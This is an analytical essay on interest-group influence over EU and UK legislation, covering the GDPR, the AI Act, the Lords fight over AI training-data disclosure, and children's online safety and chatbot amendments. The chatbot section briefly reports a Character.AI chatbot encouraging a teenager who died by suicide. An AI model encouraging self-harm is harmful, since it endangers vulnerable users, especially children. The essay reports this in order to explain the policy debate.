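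In *The Influence of Interest Groups in the European Parliament* (2012), Maja Kluger Rasmussen doubted that either side should win in general. Rasmussen followed four bills through the Parliament and interviewed 144 people to test Wilson's idea that politics is shaped by how costs and benefits are spread. The Parliament weakened the Commission's proposal on carbon dioxide emissions from vans, despite its reputation for defending the environment. Trade unions did better on working hours for self-employed lorry drivers, helped by divisions among employers and by MEPs' sympathy for employees.

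Four bills are too few for a reliable average, but they can show differences that an average hides. The results are also consistent with both larger studies being right about the laws they covered.

When business lost out in the EU negotiations of 2008–2010, the Commission wanted more regulation, and few rules would apply if negotiations failed. In the 2026 AI omnibus, the Commission proposed loosening the rules, and strict rules would apply if negotiations failed. Companies that wanted a delay therefore had the Commission on their side and stood to gain from almost any agreement. If Dür and colleagues' explanation for the earlier losses is right, business should have done better this time.

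### Early deals and the Parliament's bargaining power

If citizen groups depend on the Parliament, it matters whether informal talks strengthen or weaken it. *Reconsidering the European Parliament's Legislative Influence* (Häge and Kaeding, 2007) compares two transport laws that the Commission proposed on the same day in 2003. The same parliamentary committee and Council working party handled both. The institutions agreed on the driving licence law in early informal talks, but the law on enforcing drivers' working hours went all the way to a formal conciliation committee.

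The Parliament got a larger share of its amendments accepted in full in the early deal, on driving licences, than on working hours, but a similar share accepted at least in part. The Council fully accepted 24 per cent of the 93 amendments on driving licences and 12 per cent of the 50 on working hours. It accepted 33 and 24 per cent at least in large part, and 44 and 46 per cent at least partly.

Häge and Kaeding attribute the Parliament's success to the Council's impatience. A small group of ambassadors' deputies handled conciliation alongside dozens of other files, whereas the Parliament could spread the work across its committees. The Council was therefore willing to make concessions to finish early. An open procedure that saved the Council as much time might have produced the same concessions.

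This advantage may not have lasted, since conciliation has fallen out of use and is no longer much of a threat. In the AI Act talks, the approaching elections put pressure on the Parliament as well. A stronger Parliament also helps citizen groups only when it agrees with them, and in 2026 its mandate called for the exemption that manufacturers wanted.

### The GDPR's amendments and what survived

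Facebook, Google and other internet companies campaigned for changes to the draft GDPR in late 2012 and early 2013. The Parliament alone received more than 3,000 proposed amendments, according to Dür and colleagues.

The LobbyPlag project compared amendments with lobbying papers and found that some members had copied what lobbyists sent them. *David and Goliath* (Ruohonen 2019) quotes the project's list of sources, which includes Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce, but also privacy NGOs. At a committee meeting in 2007, Rasmussen had already heard members complain about a colleague who tabled an amendment without deleting the logo of the company that drafted it.

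LobbyPlag's organisers also classified 2,179 amendments by whether they would strengthen or weaken privacy. Members from the left and the Greens mostly tabled amendments to strengthen it, while the other parties mostly tried to weaken it. The organisers were privacy campaigners, so a company might dispute some of their classifications. The pattern suggests that much of the copying was between people who already agreed. Ruohonen notes that lobbyists tend to avoid legislators they know to be hostile.

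Ruohonen then looked at the resources of organisations in the EU's lobbying register that said they were interested in privacy. The average business group had only slightly more money and staff than the average civil society group, but business had vastly more in total because it had many more groups. The business groups were also better connected to one another. An NGO might match any single opponent and still lack the staff to answer them all.

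Copied amendments were only proposals, and most of the serious bargaining was still to come. The Parliament adopted its position in March 2014, after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance had made privacy far more prominent. The Council followed in June 2015, and the trilogue ended that December. Three of the rules show how the result compared with the earlier versions:

| Rule | Commission, 2012 | Parliament, 2014 | Council, 2015 | Final law |
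|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fine for a company, as a share of worldwide turnover | 2 per cent | 5 per cent | 2 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Consent to the use of ordinary personal data | Must be explicit | Must be explicit | Must be unambiguous | Must be unambiguous |
| Reusing data for an incompatible purpose on the basis of a company's own legitimate interests | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed if those interests outweigh the person's | Not allowed |

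The Parliament got most of what it wanted on fines, and the Council dropped its looser rule on reusing data. Companies benefited from the weaker test for consent, though people still had to take a clear action to agree. In early 2015, Dür and colleagues had predicted that the law would pass despite opposition from Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and would probably be less far-reaching than the Commission's draft. The law did pass, and its consent rule was weaker than the draft's, but its fines were twice what the Commission had proposed.

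The GDPR is therefore a poor example of companies using a trilogue to defeat a privacy law, though lobbying may have limited their losses. Without the lobbying campaign, the Council might have accepted a requirement for explicit consent, but its members had their own reasons to prefer a more flexible rule.

### What companies wanted from the AI Act

Companies did not oppose AI regulation in principle. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 responses to a consultation that the Commission held in 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to have mandatory requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The average rating was 4.18 among businesses, 4.54 among academic institutions and 4.72 among NGOs.

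Business was also less worried about the risks of AI, averaging 3.92 compared with 4.60 for NGOs. Technology companies wanted about the same level of regulation as other businesses. The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector, so those countries' governments would have more reason to expect complaints from industry.

It is easy to tick a box in favour of human oversight before anyone has written down what it requires. The responses also came from organisations that chose to take part, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. They are evidence of what companies said they wanted at the time, but not of whether lobbying worked.

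By the summer of 2023 the rules were much more specific, and companies were openly trying to change them. Tallberg and colleagues mention an open letter in which about 150 executives called for laxer rules after the Parliament adopted its mandate. They also cite a report in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken the Act. OpenAI had argued in 2022 that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself.

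The final Act partly matches both requests. It does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and most of their developers have lighter duties than the Parliament wanted. But the Commission's 2021 draft had already classified AI by its intended use, so OpenAI was partly asking the EU to keep its original approach. The Council had also adopted a looser mandate six months before the executives' letter, and any compromise was likely to move toward it. The evidence of influence is stronger for Mistral in the dispute over foundation models.

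In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) used language models to search for such connections on a large scale, comparing lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches and amendments from 2014 to 2019. They tested the matches against records of retweets and meetings. The best method scored 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They warn that a match means only that a member and a group probably hold similar views.

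The official records have large gaps. Most of the information in the EU's lobbying register is voluntary and subject to little oversight, and Suresh and colleagues found it hard to tell from the register which members or laws a group had targeted. Since 2019, members in key positions, such as rapporteurs, have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The register does not cover a company's meetings with its own national government, so it would not have recorded Mistral's contacts in Paris.

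## The House of Lords and the fight over AI training data

Between January and June 2025, the House of Lords voted five times to help copyright owners find out which of their works AI companies had used to train models. The Commons rejected every attempt. Peers began by demanding binding disclosure and ended up with a government report and an economic assessment. The debates, amendments and votes are all public, so the dispute is much easier to follow than a trilogue.

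### How peers bargain

The Lords rarely blocks a bill, but it can delay one and embarrass ministers. When the government loses a vote there, the bill usually gains or loses a clause. The Commons can reverse the change, but ministers then have to find time for another debate and defend their position again, sometimes in front of unhappy MPs from their own party. The debate also gives campaigners and newspapers another chance to take sides. Ministers who need the rest of the bill soon may prefer to make a concession.

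Russell (2010), in *A Stronger Second Chamber*, traced what happened to 274 separate government defeats in the Lords between 1999 and 2006. The Lords' position survived wholly or substantially in 40 per cent of cases. The Commons rejected it outright in 42 per cent and offered very minor concessions in 17 per cent. Peers did better on major policies than on minor ones. Russell suggests that ministers hesitate to reverse a defeat when the press or the public agrees with the peers, or when their own MPs might rebel.

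A longer count in Russell's *The Policy Power of the Westminster Parliament* (2015) covers 406 defeats up to 2012, of which 44 per cent ended in a win or a draw for the Lords. Russell and Sciara's *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords* (2008) found that the size of the vote against the government was not a significant factor in whether the Lords got their way.

Peers choose which policies to contest, and ministers prepare for those contests, so these figures do not mean that peers can change four in ten of the policies they dislike. Under a procedure set up after 1997, ministers write a "Lords handling strategy" for each bill. Russell reports that they sometimes refuse a concession to MPs and save it for the Lords, so some apparent victories are concessions the government had already decided to make. The count also misses policies that ministers dropped in advance to avoid a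 defeat.

### Limits on the Lords

The Data (Use and Access) Bill started in the Lords in October 2024, so ministers could not use the Parliament Acts to force it through. They would have had to introduce a new bill in the Commons and pass it in two sessions. Formally, the Lords had an absolute veto, as it does over the roughly one-third of bills it considers first.

The Salisbury Convention, which restrains peers from rejecting a manifesto bill outright, dates from 1945, when Labour won a landslide but had only 16 peers, according to the Institute for Government. Peers disagreed about whether it applied to the data bill. On 4 June 2025, the Labour peer Lord Knight called the bill a manifesto commitment and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones said it was not, according to Hansard, the official report of parliamentary debates. Computing's *Lords Data Bill amendment challenge to government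 AI plans* reports that the government had mentioned a data bill in the briefing notes to its first King's Speech, which set out its programme, but not in the speech itself. Even if the convention did apply, Kidron's supporters wanted to add to the bill, not reject it.

Financial privilege is the Commons' claim to control taxation and public spending. If a Lords amendment would cost public money, the Commons can reject it for that reason alone, and by custom peers do not send the same amendment back. But MPs can waive the privilege, and Hansard's *Consideration of Lords message* (2025) records the deputy speaker saying she would enter a waiver if MPs accepted the AI amendment. Privilege therefore let ministers reject the amendment without debating its merits, but did not require them to reject it.

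The last limit is double insistence. If the Lords insists on an amendment and the Commons insists on rejecting it, the whole bill falls unless either house proposes alternative wording.

### The first version of the amendment

AI developers train their models on huge amounts of text, pictures and music, much of it under copyright. In Britain, copying a protected work requires the owner's permission unless an exception applies, but owners cannot enforce this without knowing who copied what. In one survey of artists, 22 per cent said AI companies had used their work for training and 63 per cent were unsure, according to the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

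In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on changing copyright law. Its preferred option was an exception that would let AI companies copy works for training unless the owner opted out. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and former film producer who had also campaigned for children's safety online, wanted owners to have more control. She used the data bill, which was already before the Lords, to pursue that aim.

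Her first set of clauses was the most demanding. As HSF Kramer's *Data (Use and Access) Bill amendments could require transparency from webcrawlers* (2025) sets out, ministers would have had to make regulations requiring AI companies with a significant number of British users, or that targeted the British market, to

- comply with UK copyright law wherever in the world they trained their models;
- name their web crawlers (the programs that collect material from websites) and explain what each was for;
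- disclose which web addresses they had copied from, with enough detail to identify individual works, and update the information monthly; and
- let owners block an AI crawler without making their pages harder to find in search engines.

The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, would have enforced these rules, which went much further than the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide a summary of their training content.

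The Lords passed the clauses by 145 votes to 126 on 28 January 2025, and both Labour and Conservative peers rebelled against their leaders. The technology minister, Lord Vallance, replied that it would be premature to legislate without evidence of the effects, according to Press Gazette's *Lords amendments offer AI copyright protection for publishers* (2025). The Conservative front bench also wanted to wait for the consultation.

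A Commons committee removed the clauses in March. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, tried and failed to restore them in May, according to Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms 'ping pong' continues*. The government instead added its own clauses, which required ministers to publish within 12 months an assessment of the economic impact of the options in the consultation and a report on the use of copyright works in AI.

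### Ping-pong in May and June

When the bill returned to the Lords, Kidron proposed a new version, and the two houses sent it back and forth for about a month. The UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Amendments* prints each text with the Commons' reason for rejecting it.

| Version | What it would have required | Vote in the Lords | Response of the Commons |
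|---|---|---|---|
| January clauses | Disclosure, compliance with UK copyright law and enforcement by a regulator | 145 to 126 | Committee removed them in March |
| Amendment 49B, week of 12 May | Draft regulations within 12 months, with disclosure of training data and compulsory enforcement | Passed, with 125 votes for the government | Rejected by 297 to 168 on 14 May, because of the cost to public funds |
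| Amendment 49D, week of 19 May | Draft regulations within six months of the government's report, with disclosure but optional enforcement | 287 to 118 | Rejected on 22 May, because of the cost to public funds |
| Amendment 49F, 2 June | A ministerial statement and a draft bill on disclosure within three months of the report | 242 to 116 | Rejected by 317 to 185 on 3 June, as unnecessary and too soon |
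| Amendment 49F again, 4 June | The same | 221 to 116 | Rejected on 10 June, with a wider and earlier report offered instead |
| Amendment 49U, 11 June | A public statement by AI developers of the unlicensed works they used | Withdrawn without a vote | None needed |

Amendment 49B would still have required AI companies to give copyright owners an effective way to find every work of theirs in the training data, though ministers could have applied lighter rules to small firms. But it no longer required companies to obey British copyright law wherever they trained their models. This was a big loss, because the government knew of no leading AI model trained in a British data centre. A novelist might have learned from the disclosures that an American company had copied her books, and then found that American law decided whether the copying was legal.

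The Commons rejected 49B on financial privilege, because enforcing it would cost money. The minister responsible, Chris Bryant, also opposed it on its merits. He said it "would do nothing today", since the regulations were months away, and that Parliament should deal with transparency, licensing and enforcement together. Privilege prevented peers from sending the same text back. One MP who admitted having little respect for the Lords regretted this and said peers had "played a blinder", according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025).

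According to the PPA, the magazine publishers' trade body, Kidron rewrote the amendment to meet the objection about cost. The new version, 49D, let ministers decide whether to include enforcement. It won the largest majority of any Lords vote with a full count in the table, but the Commons still rejected it on grounds of cost.

By June she was asking only for a statement and a draft bill, which would not have bound AI companies until Parliament passed it. The Commons now objected to the content of the proposal, saying that the statement was unnecessary because a report had already been promised, and that it was inappropriate to require draft legislation within three months of that report.

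On 2 June the government offered some concessions. Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records Baroness Jones, the minister in the Lords, promising to publish the report and the assessment within nine months instead of twelve. The report would also cover enforcement and models trained abroad, and ministers would publish a progress statement after six months if the work was unfinished. Kidron said she had not heard of these offers before and that they did not amount to a real change.

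Two days later the government put its offers into formal amendments, but the Lords voted to insist on the draft bill instead. The Commons sent the same offers back on 10 June. Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a crossbench peer and composer, then proposed an amendment to write a disclosure duty into copyright law itself. Copyright owners would have enforced it in the courts, at no cost to the government. AI companies would not have had to disclose works they had licensed, which would have given them a reason to pay for licences. The next day he said that "enough probably is enough" and withdrew the amendment.

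By then the Lords had spent nearly 44 hours on the bill, nine and a half of them on ping-pong, the exchange of amendments between the two Houses, the government chief whip complained, according to Hansard. The Act kept the government's offers. The report and assessment would probably have appeared without the last month of argument, but peers had shortened the deadline, added two subjects and secured the progress statement.

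### Why large majorities won so little

The peers had an absolute veto over the bill, and ministers were in a hurry to pass it. The government said that it would add £10 billion to the economy, create offences for sexual deepfakes and help coroners preserve data after a child's death. Ministers also wanted it to pass before the EU decided whether British data protection was good enough for personal data to keep flowing from Europe.

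But most peers wanted these things too. Kidron had campaigned for the clauses on coroners. She and her supporters preferred a bill without disclosure to no bill, so ministers had little reason to believe that these peers would let it fall. In the veto model, a body in this position has to accept what the other side offers.

Kidron gave up the threat entirely on 4 June. Before the vote, she told the Lords she would accept whatever the Commons did next, and she had confirmed with parliamentary officials that her motion could not itself kill the bill. The promise probably won her votes, because peers could support her without risking the rest of the bill. But it also let ministers send back an offer the Lords had just refused.

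Her support was already falling, from 287 votes to 242 and then 221. On 2 June the Conservative front bench said it could not engage in "protracted ping-pong" and would ultimately respect the elected house, though many Conservative peers kept voting with her. Two Labour peers who had backed her earlier, Lord Knight and Lord Brennan, declined to on 4 June. Both still agreed with her about copyright but thought the Commons had made its decision.

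Peers had more success elsewhere in the same bill. Baroness Owen secured a ban on creating sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent, or asking someone else to create them. Bryant said he did not think the ban would have been in the bill without her. Labour's manifesto had promised such a ban, so she and the government mainly had to agree on the wording. Kidron, by contrast, was asking ministers to commit on a question they were still trying to keep open.

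The outcome also suited AI developers. In the debate of 4 June, Lord Russell of Liverpool, a crossbencher, quoted Google's warning in its consultation response that "excessive transparency requirements" could hinder AI development. OpenAI had asked for a broad copyright exemption. Lord Russell and others suspected that ministers were trying not to offend the American government. Baroness Jones denied that the trade agreement with the United States included any side deal.

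The ministers' refusal is weak evidence of industry influence. They did what the companies wanted, but they also had their own reason to refuse, since they had not finished analysing the consultation's roughly 11,500 responses. Nothing in the debates shows that a company persuaded them to change their position on disclosure. The consultation's preferred option, which ministers chose before most of the public argument, may be a better place to look for the companies' influence.

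### What the government published

The government issued its progress statement on 15 December 2025, according to Lewis Silkin's *Opt out cop out* (2026). The Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its own report on 6 March 2026, before the government's full report was due. DLA Piper (2026) says the committee rejected a broad new exception for AI training and called for detailed disclosure duties in law. This was roughly what Kidron had sought the year before.

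The UK Government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 March, the last day allowed. In it, the Government dropped the opt-out plan as its preferred option. Only 3 per cent of consultation respondents had supported the plan, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. Creative businesses thought an opt-out would be impractical, while some in the AI industry thought it would still leave Britain less attractive than other countries.

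The government did not choose a replacement. It said it would not reform copyright until it was confident of the effects on the economy and the public. It agreed that more disclosure would help copyright owners assert their rights, but proposed only to develop best practice with industry, which might inform later legislation. The economic assessment did not give overall figures for the costs and benefits of the four options because the government considered the evidence too uncertain.

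The report also proposed ending copyright protection for works that a computer generates without a human author. According to Osborne Clarke, the government planned to consult in summer 2026 on digital replicas, which imitate a real person's voice or face, and to consider a new right for the person imitated.

Kidron's supporters can fairly claim to have helped defeat the opt-out. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* describes the two documents as part of the compromise that ended the ping-pong, so the Lords at least set a deadline for ministers to explain their position. The debates also kept the subject in the news, and musicians such as Elton John and Paul McCartney joined the campaign.

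Still, the consultation responses alone gave ministers a good reason to retreat. By 14 May 2025, after only the first round of ping-pong, a newspaper had reported that the technology secretary no longer preferred the opt-out. Peers had been attacking the plan since January, so the effect of their pressure is hard to separate from that of the responses. The retreat left the existing law in place. Training in Britain still requires permission, but the law does not ensure that owners learn whether anyone has copied their work.

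### Scattered creators or a second industry

Peers often described the dispute as one between large technology companies and the 2.4 million people who work in Britain's creative industries. Many of these workers are a diffuse interest. Lord Berkeley said he knew composers, writers and painters who earned as little as £2 or £50 from copyright. Someone in that position cannot hire experts to find out what is in a training dataset. Public disclosure would give them information they could not get alone, and the burden would fall on a fairly small number of AI companies.

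But the campaign also had a well-organised industry behind it. Lord Black, who spoke for the January amendments, was deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, and the newspaper industry's trade association welcomed the vote. Lord Clement-Jones chaired a society that collects royalties for authors. Many responses to the government's consultation repeated or built on template letters that interested groups or individuals had circulated. Diffuse interests usually find it difficult to organise large numbers of people in this way.

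The creative industries are also large. The government values them at £146 billion a year and the AI sector at £12 billion. The creative figure includes £62 billion from software and computer services, to which much of the AI sector belongs, but the remaining £84 billion is still seven times the size of the AI sector. During the June debate Lord Cromwell, another crossbencher, said he hoped peers would be as enthusiastic about protecting the property of people "perhaps less good at presenting their case".

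Disclosure would have helped individual creators only as far as they could act on it. A songwriter who found her song in a dataset would still have to sue, perhaps in a foreign court. A record label could use the same information to negotiate a licence for its whole catalogue. The government's assessment found that most reported licensing deals were between large copyright owners and large AI developers.

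Lord Brennan, who agreed with Kidron about disclosure, was concerned for the creators. He expected the major labels to strike deals with companies that make AI music generators, possibly taking shares in them, while musicians had no part in the negotiations. None of the amendments in ping-pong said how a label or publisher should share its licence fees with the people who made the work. Royalty societies and unions might have negotiated for them, but the amendments did not provide for that either.

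Kidron's case does not depend on small creators receiving most of the money, because they would have benefited from knowing who had copied their work even if large copyright owners benefited more. On the evidence, peers were defending an alliance between the two groups, which shared an interest in disclosure but differed over what should come afterwards.

People who use AI also had a stake, but they were much less visible in the debates. In *Lords amend DUAB to require transparency in relation to AI models*, published by Privacy Laws & Business, Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the amendment would limit access to data and defeat the purpose of the bill. The government warned in its assessment that AI companies might delay products or leave Britain if licensing became too expensive. That warning was about an option to require licences in all cases,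 and a duty to disclose would have been a smaller burden.

### The case against the peers

The government's main constitutional objection was that unelected peers were holding up an elected government's programme. Unlike MPs, peers cannot be voted out for making the wrong decision. Baroness Jones said that the Commons had backed the bill four times and had made its view of the amendments clear. She warned that peers might cause a bill with many useful measures to fail over a single issue.

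Ministers also objected to the choice of bill, which Bryant said was "never intended to be about artificial intelligence, intellectual property and copyright", according to Wiggin's *AI and copyright*. Kidron had attached her cause to a bill that ministers needed for other reasons, much as an American senator might attach one to a budget, and even people who liked the cause could object to the method. The complaint became weaker on 7 May, when Bryant himself amended the bill's official description to mention copyright and AI, as TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records. He needed the new wording for the government's own clauses on the subject.

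Kidron's supporters replied that they were asking the Commons to think again, which is the purpose of a revising chamber. The Commons had twice relied on financial privilege instead of answering their argument, and Kidron said MPs had overturned the June amendment in less than 40 minutes. Long disputes also had precedents. Lord Russell of Liverpool counted 14 earlier bills since 1997 that had started in the Lords and gone through at least three rounds of ping-pong.

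The objection is strongest against the vote of 4 June. By then the Commons had rejected three versions in three weeks, and ministers had made a small offer. It is weaker against the earlier rounds, when peers changed their wording to meet the Commons' objections and ministers offered nothing new in return. The ping-pong delayed the bill by about a month, and peers let it pass without the provision most of them had voted for.

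## Lords amendments on children's data and online safety

Before Baroness Kidron lost the fight over AI training data, she helped write protections for children into two major Acts. In 2026 peers tried to add more protections covering social media and AI chatbots. They got most of what they wanted on social media but very little on chatbots, although bereaved parents campaigned for both.

### The children's design code

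The Data Protection Bill of 2017 let children consent to a website's use of their data from the age of 13, instead of the GDPR's default of 16. It had no rules on how the website should then treat those children. Kidron's first amendment would have made consent from under-16s valid only on services that met minimum standards of "age-appropriate design". The Information Commissioner would have set the standards, which might have included private settings by default and hiding a child's location.

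The minister, Lord Ashton, refused on 6 November, and Hansard's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2017) records his reasons. He argued that websites might exclude under-16s instead of improving, and that children might then lie about their age, switch to less careful foreign sites or use a VPN, which disguises where a user is. He said courts had acquitted men who met underage girls on adults-only sites and said they believed the girls were adults. He also doubted that the commissioner could finish the standards before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and said a rule tied to consent would miss services that used children's data on other legal grounds.

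Five weeks later Ashton put his name to a new version. It required the commissioner to write a code within 18 months of the Act for all services "likely to be accessed by children", whether or not they relied on consent. This met his objections about timing and legal grounds, but not those about lying and VPNs. Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and crossbench peers spoke in favour of it on 11 December, according to Hansard (2017). Kidron's co-sponsors were Lord Stevenson from Labour and Baroness Harding, a Conservative who had run the telecoms company TalkTalk. TalkTalk and Sky had said the standards were technically feasible.

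The result is section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018. A company may depart from the code if it can show that it complies with data protection law in another way. But courts and the commissioner must take the code into account, and the largest fines for breaking the law reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The government had good reasons to avoid a long dispute, because it had lost its Commons majority in June 2017 and needed the bill in force by May 2018.

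The code applied in full from September 2021. That summer, Instagram began making new accounts private by default for under-16s, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. The timing suggests that the code influenced the companies. But they made these changes in many countries, and American legislators were also pressing them at the time. The changes are also not evidence that children came to less harm.

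Companies also change products without an amendment from the Lords. In June 2026 ministers gave Apple and Google three months to plan stronger protections against children sharing nude images. Both made commitments. According to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, called these a step in the right direction but too small for the problem. She promised legislation.

Kidron and the government later strengthened the code's legal basis through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, the same bill she tried to use for copyright. 5Rights Foundation's *UK bolsters legal basis of Age Appropriate Design Code* explains that services must now take account of children's need for greater protection when designing how they use data. Kidron founded and chairs 5Rights, a children's charity.

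### The Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Bill already required platforms to protect children when it reached the Lords in 2023, but it left much of the detail to companies and ministers. Kidron joined a Conservative peer, a Labour peer and the Bishop of Oxford in proposing a package of amendments. They wanted firm age checks for pornography and a list of harms to children in the Act itself. Barnardo's *Online Safety Briefing* (2023) counted 24 civil society organisations supporting the package.

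The government responded by writing amendments of its own:

| Subject | Bill as it reached the Lords | Online Safety Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Age verification was one example of a measure that companies might take | Services that allow pornography must use "highly effective" age checks |
| Risks to children | Ministers would list the most harmful content later | The Act lists it, including pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders |
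| Data after a child's death | No special route for coroners or parents | The regulator, Ofcom, can obtain a child's data for a coroner, and the largest platforms need a procedure for parents' requests |

The first change, which appears in the UK Parliament's amendment paper, *Online Safety Bill*, sets a new standard for age checks that Mishcon de Reya's *The Online Safety Bill* (2023) describes as a "high bar". The checks must be highly effective at correctly determining whether a user is a child, so asking visitors to tick a box would not be enough.

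There is strong evidence that peers and campaigners influenced the rules on data after a death. The minister, Lord Parkinson, and Labour, crossbench and Liberal Democrat peers put their names to the new clause. Bereaved families had campaigned for it with Kidron. One of them was Ian Russell, whose daughter Molly died aged 14 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide. When the bill returned to the Commons, Sajid Javid, a former Conservative minister, said ministers had worked on the amendment with him, Kidron and the families (Hansard, 2023).

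The families did not win parents' own rights to a dead child's data in 2023, though ministers said they would deal with these in a later bill. Kidron had also wanted the Act to name risks from a service's design, such as feeds that keep recommending violent or self-hating material, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 23 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Online Safety Act 2023*. The Act's lists instead describe kinds of content, and the argument over addictive design returned in 2026.

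By April 2026 Ofcom had about 100 investigations under way. Peers from several parties still thought enforcement was too slow, and Kidron pointed out that the Act rules out a formal review until two years after the last of its main duties takes effect.

### Social media for under-16s

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill had no age limit for social media when it reached the Lords. On 21 January 2026 peers voted by 261 to 150 to add one, according to UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026). Lord Nash, a Conservative former minister, proposed the amendment with crossbench, Liberal Democrat and Labour co-sponsors. It would have given ministers a year to require platforms to keep out under-16s with highly effective age checks.

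Coast FM's *Logging off* (2026) reported that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had at first opposed a ban, but that his own MPs were pressing him to accept one. In March the Commons rejected Nash's amendment and gave the technology secretary the power to introduce a ban or other restrictions. The government had just opened a consultation and did not want to decide before it ended.

The Lords insisted on the ban, but in April they stopped asking for their original text and tried to tighten the government's power instead, winning by 284 votes to 158 on 20 April. Ministers then offered to change "may" to "must", which would require them to use the power. Nash told peers on 27 April that this was not enough, and the Lords insisted once more.

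The two houses settled the next day, as Hansard (2026) records. Under the final text, the minister must

- use the power after the consultation, in whatever way he or she considers appropriate;
- report on progress within three months of the Act; and
- put the first regulations before Parliament within 12 months of that report, or up to six months later after explaining the delay.

The duty does not mention a ban, and ministers promised only in debate to impose "some form of age or functionality" restrictions on under-16s whatever the consultation found. Munira Wilson, a Liberal Democrat MP, had pointed out in the Commons that the deadlines added up to 21 months. In the Lords, her colleague Lord Clement-Jones proposed a shorter timetable, with nine months for the regulations, but the Conservatives had accepted the deal and he lost by 181 votes to 91.

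The government moved faster than either timetable required. It announced a ban in June and put the regulations before Parliament on 8 December, just over seven months after the deal. Platforms covered by the rules must keep out under-16s from 26 May 2027. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport expects these platforms to include YouTube, Instagram, TikTok, X, Reddit and Discord, but not messaging apps or educational services (*Childhood first*, 2026).

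Peers can claim much of the credit for the timing of the ban. The Commons created the power as an alternative to their amendment, and without that power ministers would have needed another bill. The duty also remained in force when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer. It is harder to judge whether Britain would have had a ban anyway. Labour MPs wanted one before the Lords voted, and nine in ten parents who answered the consultation supported it, although people with strong views are more likely to respond.

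### AI chatbots

The Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the internet or let users share the output, but not chatbots that only write their own replies to one person. This gap affects many families, since eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

Kidron used the Crime and Policing Bill to try to close the gap. On 2 March 2026 peers voted 145 to 121 against her plan for risk assessments of AI systems that might generate child abuse images. On 18 March they voted 203 to 148 for the first of a set of chatbot amendments. It made it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or encourages threats to public safety, or to supply one without assessing these risks. Clement-Jones explained that other amendments in the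 set dealt with coercive design and made senior executives personally liable.

According to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Kidron's main concern was that parents had nowhere to get help. Police look for a human offender in child grooming cases, and Ofcom has no duty to act on individual complaints. Two weeks earlier, Megan Garcia had come to Parliament to talk about her son, Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide after a Character.AI chatbot encouraged him. Kidron said that his death had led the company to restrict the chatbot to adults, but that many other chatbots remained open to children.

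Peers also passed the government's own amendment, by 83 votes to 64, which let ministers extend the Online Safety Act to more AI services by regulation. Kidron objected that it did not define a chatbot, covered only illegal content and did nothing about weak enforcement. Ministers replied that they shared her aim and needed time to consult on rules that would work.

The Commons rejected Kidron's amendments and offered a report by the end of the year. On 16 April the Lords decided by 121 votes to 115 not to insist on them, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Support for her side had fallen by 88 votes in a month. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 therefore contains the government's power but not the new offences.

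Ministers have not yet used this power. On 8 December they opened a consultation on which services to cover and what to require of them, and it closes on 26 January 2027. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says regulations will follow later in 2027. They would make providers assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, with fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. These duties would not cover a chatbot that manipulates a lonely child without producing anything illegal.

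### Why some amendments survived

| Measure | Cross-party sponsors? | Who spoke for the victims | Government's view beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design code | Yes | Children's charities | Against the first version, but planning its own online safety measures | Law, as statutory guidance |
| Age checks and listed harms | Yes | Charities and bereaved families | Already sponsoring a bill to protect children online | Law |
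| Data after a child's death | Yes | Bereaved families | Promised amendments at an early stage | Law |
| Social media for under-16s | Yes | Bereaved families | Against, with its own MPs divided | A power that ministers must use |
| Chatbot offences | Yes | Bereaved families | Wanted a power of its own instead | A power that ministers may use |

All these campaigns had cross-party support and sympathetic victims, so those factors cannot explain the different results, though they may be necessary. Cost cannot explain them either, because none of the measures needed much public money. Companies would pay for most of the changes, and industry fees will fund the extra £20 million that Ofcom is due to receive next year. The Commons rejected two of the copyright amendments because of their cost, but ministers also opposed those on their merits.

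The government's attitude explains more. Every successful measure reached the Act in a form that ministers had written or signed. Peers did best when they could turn a demand into a measure such as a code or a power with a deadline, which left ministers or a regulator to settle the details. That was much harder with a set of new crimes.

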